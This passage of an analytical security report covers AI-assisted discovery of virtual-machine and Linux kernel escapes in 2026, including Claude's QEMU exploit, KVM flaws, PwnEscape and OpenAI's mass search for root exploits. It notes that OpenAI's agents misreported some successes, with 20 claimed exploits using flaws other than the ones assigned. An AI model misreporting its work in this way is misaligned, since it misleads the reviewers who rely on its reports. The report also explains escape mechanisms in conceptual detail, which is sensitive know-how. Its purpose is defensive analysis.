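If Claude started from the fix, the danger lies in the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Open-source developers generally have to publish their fixes. In a description posted 41 days before QEMU 11.0.0 came out, Lureau identified the faulty calculation, the change that had exposed it and the reads and writes that might result. Carlini and colleagues call a fix "a roadmap to the bug". To test how well Mythos Preview could follow one, they gave it a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable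 and produced working exploits for more than half of those, with no human help after the initial prompt.

One of these exploits cost less than $1,000 and took half a day. It began with a fuzzer's report of an illegal read, but the same bug also allowed a write, which the model used to get full control. These attacks started from a user account on the machine, so they were not escapes from a guest. Carlini and colleagues concede that the model might have relied on training data about the older flaws, but they doubt it because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new ones. Even so, operators who wait a month to install a patch can no longer assume that attackers will need that long to understand it.

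If Claude found the flaw by itself, users were in danger before the fix was public. Developers keep a reported flaw secret while they work on it, assuming that other people are unlikely to find it in the meantime. Almost five months passed between the Zero Day Initiative's report and the public fix. During that time, anyone with a similar model and an interest in QEMU might have found the same overflow.

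To test whether the model can find the flaw unaided, researchers could give it QEMU's code from before 11 March, without an internet connection, and count how often it succeeds. QEMU's users would learn from the result whether secrecy had protected them, but not what happened in Calif's session.

In both cases, the flaw remains exploitable for someone running an older version until they install the new release. UTM's users also depend on UTM's developers for the fix, because the app contains its own copy of QEMU. When Calif published its exploit, QEMU's developers had not yet added the fix to the 10.x versions they still maintained. Debian's *CVE-2026-3886* shows that a fix later reached Debian 13 with QEMU 10.0.10.

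Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3886* (2026) gave the flaw high priority because it allows an escape, but on 27 August it still listed two long-term releases, 24.04 and 26.04, as vulnerable. The listing may overstate the danger for 24.04. Ubuntu dates the flaw from the 2023 change, but that change left pixman's check in place on Linux hosts. A later change removed the check there, six months after 24.04 came out. Unless Ubuntu added that later change to its 24.04 package, a Linux host running that release should still refuse the oversized image.

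Fixes reach older versions only if somebody decides to carry them over. QEMU's *[GIT PULL 00/15] Various UI/security-related fixes for 11.1* (2026), a batch prepared in July 2026, included several fixes for the VNC server and the display device. In the discussion, the maintainer of the older versions thought that probably all of them should go into those versions too, and asked whether any should be left out.

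### Defences that slow an attack and defences that stop it

Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken defences that work by making exploitation tedious. They expect hard barriers to remain valuable, such as the randomisation of kernel addresses and the rule that a program cannot execute memory it can also write to.

Calif's exploit made QEMU call code that was already there, so it could escape the virtual machine without breaking the rule about memory.

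Address randomisation is harder to classify. An attacker who can only write to memory cannot keep guessing addresses, because a wrong guess will probably crash the monitor and end the guest. Randomisation stopped the attack until Claude found a way to read memory. After that it was mostly friction, and when the layout put the first target out of reach, the model used another. Randomisation is therefore a hard barrier only while the attacker has no leak, and a large monitor has many features that send data to a guest. Carlini and colleagues provide evidence against their own example. In one of their Linux exploits, the model started with a flaw that revealed a single byte and used it repeatedly until it had located the kernel.

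Process sandboxing still applies when an attacker controls the virtual machine monitor and knows everything about its memory. The App Store listing *UTM Virtual Machines* promotes Apple's sandbox as a way to protect the user's data from malware in a guest. Claude's exploit escaped the guest, but Ryan A. accepts that getting past the sandbox would require another flaw. He suspects that the sandbox is weak but has not yet shown that it is.

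That counts as a hard barrier, because an attacker has to break different code rather than repeat the same steps, but it is only as strong as that code. Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped two sandbox layers, so a model may be able to find the second flaw too. The Calif case is no evidence either way, because nobody reported an attempt.

Removing a device is the clearest hard barrier of the three. A guest cannot exploit a display device that the host does not offer, however capable the model writing the attack is. Switching off only the VNC server would have blocked Claude's method of reading memory, but an attacker who found another leak could still have used the write.

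A device's code may stay active after an administrator removes the device, as with VENOM's floppy controller. Building the monitor without that code avoids this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-3842* describes another QEMU flaw from 2026, in a debugging device for Windows guests, that did not affect Red Hat Enterprise Linux because Red Hat had left the device out of its build. This protection did not depend on knowing about the flaw beforehand. On most servers, an operator can also leave out displays, sound cards and floppy drives, but rarely the network card.

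## July to October 2026: escapes through the host's Linux kernel

Calif's exploit depended on devices that a small monitor doesn't have. By September 2026, security companies had another reason to recommend small monitors, because flaws in the Linux kernel had made containers look unsafe for running hostile code. Cybernews reported that 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities had been published since January. That count doesn't show how many an attacker could use, but several gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

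### Why kernel flaws pushed people towards microVMs

Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws from May 2026, lets an ordinary user become root on most major Linux distributions. According to AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), the flaws are in optional parts of the kernel, including some that handle encrypted network traffic. In a follow-up notice, AWS (2026) listed its container services ECS, EKS and Fargate among those that needed patches.

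In July, kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-72018, a flaw in code that IBM's mainframes used to let virtual machines communicate through shared memory. The code could not run on a typical PC until recently, when kernel developers restructured it and added a simulated device that let any x86 Linux machine run it. XBOW, a company whose AI system searches for vulnerabilities, found that the code let an attacker write 16 bytes where they didn't belong. Human reviewers had thought such a write too weak to matter, but XBOW's system used it to gain root access. The attacker needs permission to administer the network, which many privileged containers have.

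In a microVM, an attacker who uses flaws like these gains control of only the guest's kernel. Depthfirst therefore recommended moving untrusted code to Firecracker or Kata Containers, which runs containers inside virtual machines.

Ed Woodruff, a security engineer who makes videos as Low Level, pointed out that one researcher had already found four vulnerabilities in KVM. But he argued that the rest of the kernel contains orders of magnitude more, so a program confined to a virtual machine has far fewer to exploit. This is Madnick and Donovan's argument about size, applied to the parts of one kernel.

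By this argument, two parts of the host's kernel remain exposed: KVM, and the code that handles a guest's packets and disk blocks. By September, Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher Woodruff had in mind, had published three escapes through KVM. An escape through the network code followed in October.

### Januscape: the wrong kind of page

In early July, *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) announced a use-after-free in KVM (CVE-2026-53359) that let a guest attack its host on both Intel and AMD processors. The flaw had been in the kernel since August 2010, in the code for shadow page tables, which KVM still needs for nested virtualization.

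KVM builds shadow tables out of pages with 512 entries each. It also keeps a reverse index of the shadow entries that point to each page of guest memory. When KVM deletes a shadow entry, it must also remove the matching record from this index.

A guest can describe a 2-megabyte stretch of memory with one large entry or with a table of 512 small ones. With a large entry, the 512 small pages it covers are consecutive, so KVM can calculate any page's number from the first. With a table, each entry can point anywhere, so KVM has to store the page numbers. KVM therefore needs a different type of shadow page for each case.

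To save work, KVM looks for an existing shadow page before it creates one. The faulty code compared only the page's address in guest memory, not its type. After a guest replaced a large entry with a table, KVM could reuse the shadow page made for the large entry. It then calculated page numbers that it should have looked up.

Suppose that the reused shadow page starts at guest page 1,000, and that entry 5 of the guest's new table points to page 7,000:

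recorded in the index under: 7,000
removed from the index under: 1,000 + 5 = 1,005

KVM finds nothing to remove at 1,005, so the record under 7,000 stays in the index. It remains there after KVM has released the shadow page, according to the kernel developers' description, which Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* and OSV's *CVE-2026-53359* reproduce. The next time KVM uses guest page 7,000, such as to check whether the guest has changed it, KVM follows the record to memory that may now belong to another part of the kernel.

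The Hacker News (2026) reports that the kernel usually detects that its records are inconsistent and stops the whole machine, including every other customer's guest. Less often, another part of the kernel has already started using the released page, and KVM writes a value into it. The attacker can influence where this write lands but not what it contains. Kim said he had turned it into an exploit that ran code as root on the host.

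Kim published only a program that crashes the host, so outsiders could not test his claim of a full escape. He had used Januscape as a zero-day in kvmCTF, and Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that he received $250,000. Google pays that amount only for a full escape, so the reward is good evidence for his claim.

An attacker needs root in the guest, which most cloud customers have, and a host that offers nested virtualization. The choice of monitor makes no difference. Kim also warned that Red Hat Enterprise Linux and some other distributions let any user on the host open KVM's device file. On those systems, a person with an ordinary account could start a virtual machine and use the flaw to become root on the host.

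Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, fixed Januscape by adding one line that compares the shadow page's type as well as its address. KVM's developers had fixed a similar mismatch in the same code in May, in which the page numbers differed. That fix was correct for the reported case, but it left the type mismatch in place for another month.

The short omission survived for sixteen years in the kernel that runs most clouds. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said reviewers had paid the shadow code little attention because most virtual machines rely on the hardware's page tables and never run it. He added that Google's reward had motivated one researcher, whereas AI tools could soon search every neglected part of the kernel at once.

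His remark was a forecast, and Januscape is not evidence for it, because Kim doesn't mention a language model in his announcement. Kim may have used one, but there is no reason to count the flaw as an AI discovery without a report that he did.

### ITScape and Zapscape

Kim had already published an escape called ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) in June. It affects only hosts with 64-bit ARM processors and doesn't need nested virtualization. The flaw is in KVM's emulation of an interrupt controller, the component that delivers signals from devices to the right processor. KVM stores recent routing decisions and counts the references to each one. If two operations overlapped at the wrong moment, KVM could drop the same reference twice and release a decision that was still in use. AWS's *ALAS2023-2026-1894* describes the fix as dropping the reference "only for the erased entry".

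Kim wrote in *ITScape* that he believed this was the first public research on escaping a KVM guest on ARM. His published program runs commands as root on the host, but it also sets up part of the attack from the host, which a real guest could not do. He said a complete exploit exists but that he has not released it. He also advised readers to check whether a guest alone could trigger any later flaw of this type. The public program shows that the flaw can lead to control of the kernel, but not that a rented guest can carry out the whole attack.

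The third flaw, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), is in the same shadow code as Januscape but has a different cause. KVM limits how many shadow pages it keeps. When it reaches the limit, it removes some pages together with the ones below them in the tree of tables. KVM released those lower pages without checking whether any of them was also the top of another set of tables still in use.

Zapscape requires root in the guest and nested virtualization. On Intel processors, the host must also offer guests both four-level and five-level nested page tables, so fewer Intel hosts are exposed. In *Zapscape*, Kim published a program that performs the full attack on an emulated AMD processor. It would need changes to work against a real cloud, but Kim thought these would not be difficult. The program targets Linux 7.1.3, the release that fixed Januscape, so operators who updated promptly in early July were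 still vulnerable to a second escape through the same part of KVM.

Kim's pages on ITScape and Zapscape don't mention a language model either. He said more KVM flaws would appear and recommended that operators set up a patching routine they could sustain.

### Nested virtualization as a risk

Another researcher, Oren Yomtov of Terra Security, reported a fourth KVM flaw of 2026 to the cloud provider DigitalOcean. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, when a virtual processor running a nested guest received a reset signal under certain conditions, KVM kept using a page table that it had already released. If an attacker could then control what the kernel stored in that page, the processor would treat the contents as a valid table, and the guest could reach the host's memory, including other customers' data.

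Yomtov's team read about 127 gigabytes of memory on a DigitalOcean host and made a controlled write of 32 bytes. This is stronger evidence of danger to customers than an attack on an emulated processor. KVM's developers had introduced the flaw in 2022 while fixing a different problem with nested virtualization, and they corrected it in November 2026. TecAdmin's account doesn't mention an AI model.

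| Flaw | Host processor | Needs nested virtualization | In the kernel | Publicly demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | ARM | no | April 2024 to June 2026 | root on an emulated host, with some help from the host's side |
| Januscape | Intel, AMD | yes | August 2010 to June 2026 | crash of the host |
| Zapscape | AMD, some Intel configurations | yes | July 2020 to July 2026 | root on an emulated host |
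| CVE-2026-99312 | AMD | yes | 2022 to November 2026 | reads and a small write on a provider's host |

The escape Wilhelm published in 2021 also needed nested virtualization, so all four of these attacks through KVM on x86 processors depended on it. The team that built the VAX security kernel had deliberately left the feature out.

Most operators can also switch nesting off with one setting. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* recommends this to protect against Januscape, and Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* gives the same advice for the November flaw. It stops a guest from reaching the faulty code, along with other flaws that nobody has found yet. Nesting is off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 but on by default in newer versions of KVM, where operators have to know to switch it off.

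Switching nesting off takes a feature away from some customers, and the advice to use microVMs probably increases the number who want it. Firecracker needs KVM, so a company that rents an ordinary virtual machine can run microVMs inside it only if the provider allows nesting. The microVMs better protect the company's own system from the code it runs, but allowing nesting exposes the provider's host to every customer who has the option. Renting an entire physical server avoids this problem, because the microVMs then run without nesting. The cloud company Vercel ran its sandbox, the target of the next escape, on servers rented this way.

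### PwnEscape: a header that grew after the check

In August 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break out of Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code. It offered up to $1 million in total and up to $50,000 per finding. The sandbox runs each customer's code in a Firecracker guest on a physical server rented from Amazon. Paulos Yibelo and his team at the security company pwn.ai found a way to read the host's memory from such a guest. Vercel confirmed the flaw, which the team named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999).

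The mistake was in the host kernel's IPv4 code, not in Firecracker or KVM. A guest can leave a packet's checksum for the host to finish, with metadata that specifies where to write the result. That location should be after the IPv4 header, but the host didn't check this, so a hostile guest could make it write the checksum into the header itself.

The damage depends on the order in which the host does its work:

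1. The host receives a 28-byte packet with a 20-byte header, reads the header and accepts it.
2. Other parts of the kernel decide where to send the packet, on the basis of that header.
3. The host prepares to send the data on as fragments, which are smaller packets. It first finishes the checksum and writes it where the guest asked, over the start of the header.
4. Each fragment needs a copy of the header. The host reads the header's length again and copies that many bytes.

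The first byte of an IPv4 header contains two small numbers. One is the version, 4, and the other is the length of the header in units of four bytes. According to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, the checksum changed the length from 5 to 15, the highest value it can have:

before: 5 × 4 = 20 bytes
after: 15 × 4 = 60 bytes

The host then copied 60 bytes from a 28-byte packet, so 32 of those bytes came from whatever lay next to the packet in the host's memory.

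The outgoing packet carried these 32 bytes in the part of its header reserved for optional settings, and the attacker could collect them at the other end. If the guest sent 10,000 packets a second, the attacker would receive 320,000 bytes of host memory each second, but would have no simple way to choose which memory.

iTnews quotes Yibelo's explanation that "Different parts of Linux were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet." The flaw resembles Wilhelm's and the one in Firecracker's PCI transport, since in all three the host checked a value that later changed. In the two older flaws, however, the guest changed the value itself. The host could have prevented this by making a private copy or refusing late changes. In PwnEscape, the packet was already out of the guest's reach, and the host's own code changed it on the guest's earlier instruction. A private copy would not have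 helped.

Yibelo claims that this is an entirely new class of attack on Linux networking, Cybernews reports. These comparisons show that the general mistake is old. But if other code also trusts a header that a pending checksum can still change, there may be more flaws like it. Programmers who look only for values that a guest can alter directly would miss them.

Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced the error to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Unlike the shadow page tables, this code runs on almost every host that gives its guests a network card, so neglect is a poor explanation for why the error lasted 18 years. The length check looked correct on its own, and the checksum code did what the metadata specified, so a reviewer could find the error only by following a packet through both.

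### From 32 bytes to the host

The researchers then turned the leak into an escape. They used the leaked data to defeat address randomisation, and made chosen 64-byte writes in the kernel by controlling how it allocated memory. In the final demonstration, a program inside a Firecracker guest ran code with root privileges on the host and printed a message as proof. Firecracker kept running afterwards and the guest stayed reachable, so a customer or an operator might not have noticed anything.

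Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that they demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's production servers but took full control only of machines in their own laboratory. Some of their tests also crashed a server and all of its guests. By the end of October there was no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root on the laboratory machines, without the jailer that production hosts should have. With the jailer, the same exploit would have given the researchers a process with few rights instead of one that controlled the machine.

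It is less certain that the jailer would have stopped a determined attacker. The jailer relies on the kernel to impose restrictions, and the kernel records them in its own memory. PwnEscape let the researchers write to kernel memory before they took over Firecracker. In principle, an attacker with enough control over such writes could change those records or attack the kernel directly. Claude's QEMU exploit gave no such access to the kernel. Nobody has published an attack with PwnEscape on a jailed Firecracker.

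AWS announced on 15 October that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda or Fargate services and that their customers needed to do nothing. The statement concerned the systems that AWS runs itself, and not the servers where Vercel found the leak, because Vercel rents those through EC2 as whole physical machines and is responsible for their host kernels. Vercel and other companies that run their own KVM hosts had to install a new kernel on the host and restart it, because no change inside a guest could fix the problem.

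Organisations also disagreed about the severity. The Linux kernel's vulnerability team gave PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8, one category lower, because they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. That assumption is reasonable, since ordinary programs leave this metadata to the guest's kernel. The difference hardly matters for a cloud provider, because its customers have root in their guests anyway.

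MITRE's *CVE-2026-53359* records the same score, 8.8, for Januscape. Januscape requires nested virtualization, which an operator can switch off, while PwnEscape requires only the usual type of network card. The scores measure how bad an attack would be on a vulnerable host, not how many hosts are vulnerable, so an operator can't use them alone to decide which flaw is more urgent to fix.

### Under $700 of model use

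Unlike Kim, the people who found PwnEscape reported using a model. Their main tool was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has also tested on the Linux kernel. They ran it in Omega-Pwn, an experimental research harness (a program that gives a model tools and organises its work). They say the search took three days and that they paid less than $700 to use the model.

The researchers directed the model's investigations, tested its hypotheses and confirmed the results, so they and the model found PwnEscape together. The $700 figure excludes the researchers' time and the cost of building Omega-Pwn, and it comes from a company that gains from showing that its methods are cheap.

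Even a generous allowance for labour leaves the cost low. The earlier calculation about Google's rewards assumed that two months of a specialist's work cost $50,000, or about $830 a day. At that rate, one attempt of this kind would cost:

3 × $830 + $700 ≈ $3,200

With a reward of $50,000, a specialist would break even by succeeding in about one attempt out of sixteen, but if each attempt took two months, as Wilhelm's did, every one would have to succeed. The comparison is rough because several people may have worked on PwnEscape, and Wilhelm's two months included building a full exploit.

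Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, found the same flaw in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's reward, by giving an AI assistant the one-word hint "virtio". The hint helped a great deal because it ruled out most of the kernel. Knowing that an exploitable flaw existed also helped a great deal, and Yibelo pointed out that the search became much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. Still, the case suggests that withholding technical details when announcing an escape protects users for less time than it used to.

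Critics called the $50,000 reward far too low compared with the $250,000 that Kim had received, although it was the most that Vercel's rules allowed for one finding. One engineer claimed that the flaw would have sold for $1 million on the underground market, but he gave no evidence of a buyer. Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, agreed that something was wrong and suggested a shared fund for flaws that affect the whole industry.

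The 2024 rules of Google's contest require the flaw to be in KVM. PwnEscape would not have qualified because it was in the network code, even though it could give an attacker the same control over a host as Januscape. The contest therefore gave researchers no incentive to search the rest of the kernel, which also handles packets from guests.

### The kernel beneath a small monitor

Firecracker's small size gave no protection against any of these flaws. Its emulated network card worked as designed when it passed the guest's packet and metadata to the host kernel. The faulty IPv4 code was already twelve years old when the *Firecracker* paper appeared, and writing a monitor in Rust doesn't fix bugs in the kernel's C code.

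The paper's comparison of Firecracker's size with QEMU's leaves out the kernel code that both monitors need. An operator who replaces QEMU with Firecracker removes the display device that Claude exploited and dozens of other devices, but keeps all the kernel code in which Kim, Yomtov and Yibelo found flaws.

A virtual machine gives an attacker more influence over one part of this code than a container would. When an ordinary program in a container sends data, the host's kernel builds the packet and writes the checksum metadata itself. A guest has its own kernel, which an attacker can replace, and that kernel sends the host a finished packet and its metadata. Virtio was designed this way to save work, on the assumption that both kernels would treat the metadata as a harmless request.

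The September advice to choose microVMs over containers was still sound, since none of these escapes makes containers safer against Dirty Frag. But the escapes show that this advice is incomplete for a company that operates its own hosts. Such a company also has to keep the host's kernel up to date as carefully as it would for containers, and find out which optional features its guests can reach.

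Kernel developers can also restrict what a guest can request. The fix for PwnEscape checks in five places that a checksum starts after the IPv4 header, and the kernel drops packets that fail. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, described this as an additional safeguard and planned a fuller check of the metadata when it arrives from the guest. Checking metadata on arrival also covers code that nobody has thought to protect separately. It is not enough by itself, because the host may alter a packet after it arrives, and a position that was safe on arrival may no longer be safe when the kernel writes the checksum.

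## Autumn 2026: mass discovery and the time repair takes

The model use behind PwnEscape cost less than $700 and yielded one flaw. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on an automated search of the Linux kernel and found 948 flaws, each with a working exploit. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, classes them as local privilege escalation, which lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine become root. They are not virtual machine escapes, because a guest has no account on its host and an attacker inside one can't simply run these exploits against the host.

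### From 2,308 candidates to 948 root exploits

OpenAI used a model it had not yet released to search part of the Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, a first group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach. This was about 7 per cent of the kernel, or 2.8 million lines, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* reports. A second group read that code and listed possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw inside isolated virtual machines. For the most promising flaws, agents wrote exploits that had to work on a common Linux distribution with its standard protections switched on.

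| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents could trigger | 1,724 |
| Of these, flaws that might give root | 1,238 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents also wrote 291 programs that leak information from the kernel, which an attacker could use against address randomisation.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3 per cent of the 584 flaws that the agents could not trigger, or about 18, came from a mistaken analysis by the model. Punto Informatico describes all 584 as false positives, but TechRadar's account is more plausible because a real flaw may depend on rare timing or on hardware that the test machine lacks.

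The agents' own reports of success were less reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these reached root through a flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. Without this check, a developer could have repaired the assigned flaw and left the one the exploit used.

The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. This covers only the use of the model, not the time of the researchers who reviewed every exploit and patch. OpenAI compared the cost per flaw with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a Linux root exploit, and valued the whole set hypothetically at $18.9 million to $66.3 million. No contest would pay the same price 948 times, since the prices reflect how rare such exploits used to be.

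A smaller test gives a better comparison with human work. Google's kernelCTF contest pays for attacks on a hardened kernel with a reduced attack surface. OpenAI ran its system on an adapted version of that kernel for 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936, and obtained 21 root exploits. The contest had accepted 26 exploits of previously unknown flaws in 2026 from all its participants combined. Hardening the kernel raised the cost per exploit by only about a quarter.

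TechRadar thought OpenAI's post read like "guerilla marketing" for a model it was about to sell. The company has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers, and outsiders can't check most of them until the fixes are public. Kernel developers had repaired 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, which provides some outside evidence.

### What a root exploit is worth against a host

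These exploits become useful against a host once an attacker has taken over the monitor. If the monitor runs without root privileges, the attacker controls only an ordinary process on the host. A root exploit then gives the attacker control of the machine and all its guests. Firecracker's jailer makes this harder because its system call filter blocks access to many kernel flaws. An operator could measure how much protection the jailer adds by counting how many of the 948 exploits still work behind it.

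Januscape, Zapscape and PwnEscape all normally require control of the guest's kernel, so running untrusted code as an unprivileged user in the guest gives some protection against all three. With a root exploit for the guest's kernel, the untrusted code can remove that protection and start the attack on the host.

OpenAI's researchers advise treating a low-privileged account on an out-of-date system as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. An out-of-date guest therefore loses the extra barrier that Madnick and Donovan counted on. With the invented probabilities that illustrate their argument, neglecting updates inside the guest would make the whole attack ten times more likely to succeed, even if the monitor is unchanged. In a container the result is worse, because the attacker takes over the host's own kernel. OpenAI therefore recommends isolation tools such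 as Firecracker and gVisor.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

A count of 948 flaws does not directly show how many are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. This method, capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of flaws in code from two independent searches.

Suppose that one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, and that 20 flaws are in both lists. The second search found 20 of the first search's 100, or one in five. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 80 flaws are one-fifth of the total:

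100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

The two searches found 160 different flaws between them, so about 240 remain.

This estimate is too low when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both searches tend to find the easy ones. For example, a much larger total can produce the same three numbers if the first search finds a third of the easy flaws, the second finds a quarter of them, and each finds only 1 per cent of the hard ones.

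| | Flaws in the code | First search | Second search | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 240 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Hard to find | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2,240 | 100 | 80 | about 20 |

The formula still gives about 400, but the code contains 2,240 flaws. The overlap comes almost entirely from the easy group, so it reveals almost nothing about the size of the hard one. Using the same model for both searches makes this problem worse, because they are likely to miss the same flaws. The formula can also give too high a total. If one team reads file systems and another reads network code, they will find few of the same flaws, even when the total is small.

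Kernel flaws differ in how hard they are to find. Anthropic notes that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found in various programs were ten or twenty years old, so earlier reviewers and fuzzers had repeatedly missed them. The difficulty also depends on the searcher. In June 2026, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 root exploits for Linux. The October search, with a stronger model and perhaps a larger budget, produced about 40 times as many distinct flaws. An estimate based on searches in June would have left out most of what the next model could find.

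The 20 exploits that used the wrong flaw also suggest that usable flaws are not rare, since agents trying to exploit one flaw came across another in a tenth of the cases. These exploits could also give a rough recapture estimate of how complete OpenAI's list of candidates was. If 10 of the 20 had used flaws already on the list, the list would have contained about half of the flaws that agents stumble on in this way. But the 20 exploits may share fewer than 20 flaws, and an agent looking for a shortcut will usually take an easy one, so the list's true coverage would be lower.

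The Linux kernel's public record does not yet show the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities running out. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* reports counts of the catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each release, presented by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. The average was around 500 up to Linux 6.19, then more than 1,000 from 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2. TechSpot attributes most of the recent discoveries to AI tools and adds that the vast majority of such entries are minor or affect obsolete drivers. The rise may therefore reflect more searching of neglected code, and be weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain in the code that a guest can reach.

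### When two people find the same flaw

Overlap also matters because someone who reports a flaw privately is relying on nobody else finding it before it is repaired. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how likely rediscovery is. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws and exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a stock within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities and found that 15 to 20 per cent of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

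The two estimates differ partly because the samples do. The flaws RAND studied had stayed in private hands, so its sample favours flaws that are hard to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted flaws in products such as web browsers and Android, where many researchers seek the same rewards. At the time of both studies, almost everyone searched with fuzzers and their own judgement.

By spring 2026, the private mailing list for Linux kernel security was receiving duplicate reports every day, with two people reporting the same bug. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that this had never happened before. He said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and around ten a week over the past year. Since January it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers.

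Separate teams also found the same flaws in other projects. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and that the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. In June, Garrity cited a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the company AISLE had found and repaired well before Anthropic reported it.

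OpenAI's kernel search may provide a much higher figure. When the analysis ended after ten days, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and prepared patches for another 43, and people were reporting and discussing 299 more in public:

61 + 43 + 299 = 403
403 ÷ 948 ≈ 43 per cent

Help Net Security presents these numbers as a sign of how quickly the maintainers work, while TechRadar takes them to mean that some of the flaws were not new. TechRadar's reading has some support, because OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) makes first reports private by default, so OpenAI's own reports are unlikely to explain all 299 public discussions. OpenAI also thanked the wider security community for contributing findings. But OpenAI itself had sent hundreds of reports and patches by the time it published, so the 43 per cent is an upper limit on independent discovery during the search,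 and the real rate could be much lower.

A high rediscovery rate would be partly good news, because more overlap in the capture-recapture formula means fewer flaws left to find. But it would also mean that attackers with similar tools will probably find the flaws that defenders are still keeping quiet. At the end of the ten days, 545 of OpenAI's flaws had no public fix or discussion. Even at the rates from 2017, other people would find between 31 and 109 of them within a year.

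### Anthropic's 5,087 reports

Anthropic's public ledger allows a longer look at what happens after a model finds a flaw. Coopersmith recorded its totals on 22 May, when it had just gone online, and Anthropic's ledger gives the same totals for 2 November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
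| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number still waiting tripled. A share of 12 per cent makes repair look slower than it is, because the total includes flaws that Anthropic reported only days earlier. A fairer measure would follow the flaws reported by a certain date. The totals don't provide that directly, but they do set a limit. If all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, the patched share of that group would be:

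629 ÷ 1,596 ≈ 39 per cent

So at least three-fifths of the reports in that first group had no known patch 164 days later. The real share may differ slightly because the 1,596 probably included some duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.

Some of these reports will never lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them, and warns that they may include false positives. Other reports describe real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix. Anthropic may also be unaware of some repairs.

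Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger's totals around the start of September and found that they did not agree. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws in its summary, but the entries below it showed only 202. Eighteen flaws had a patch older than Anthropic's report. Anthropic had also withdrawn 247 entries or marked them as duplicates, more than it had marked as fixed. This made Garrity doubt the company's claim that over 91 per cent of reviewed findings were real.

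The last inference is weak because a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a retraction. Anthropic also uses the term for entries that duplicate a known issue or have a newer version elsewhere in the ledger. But Garrity was right to distrust the totals. In November, Anthropic lowered three of them, including the number of flaws reported, after it discovered that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones.

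Garrity's comparison of severity ratings helps explain the slow repairs. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Maintainers who consider a flaw less urgent will put the report further back in the queue. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl. Of five findings he received from Mythos, three were false positives, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability.

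Anthropic, like the maintainers, is a bottleneck. In June, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace up to then. Since May, the number of candidates has grown by almost 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500, so the queue is now longer. Some of this delay is deliberate, because Anthropic considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more.

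### From a patch to a restarted host

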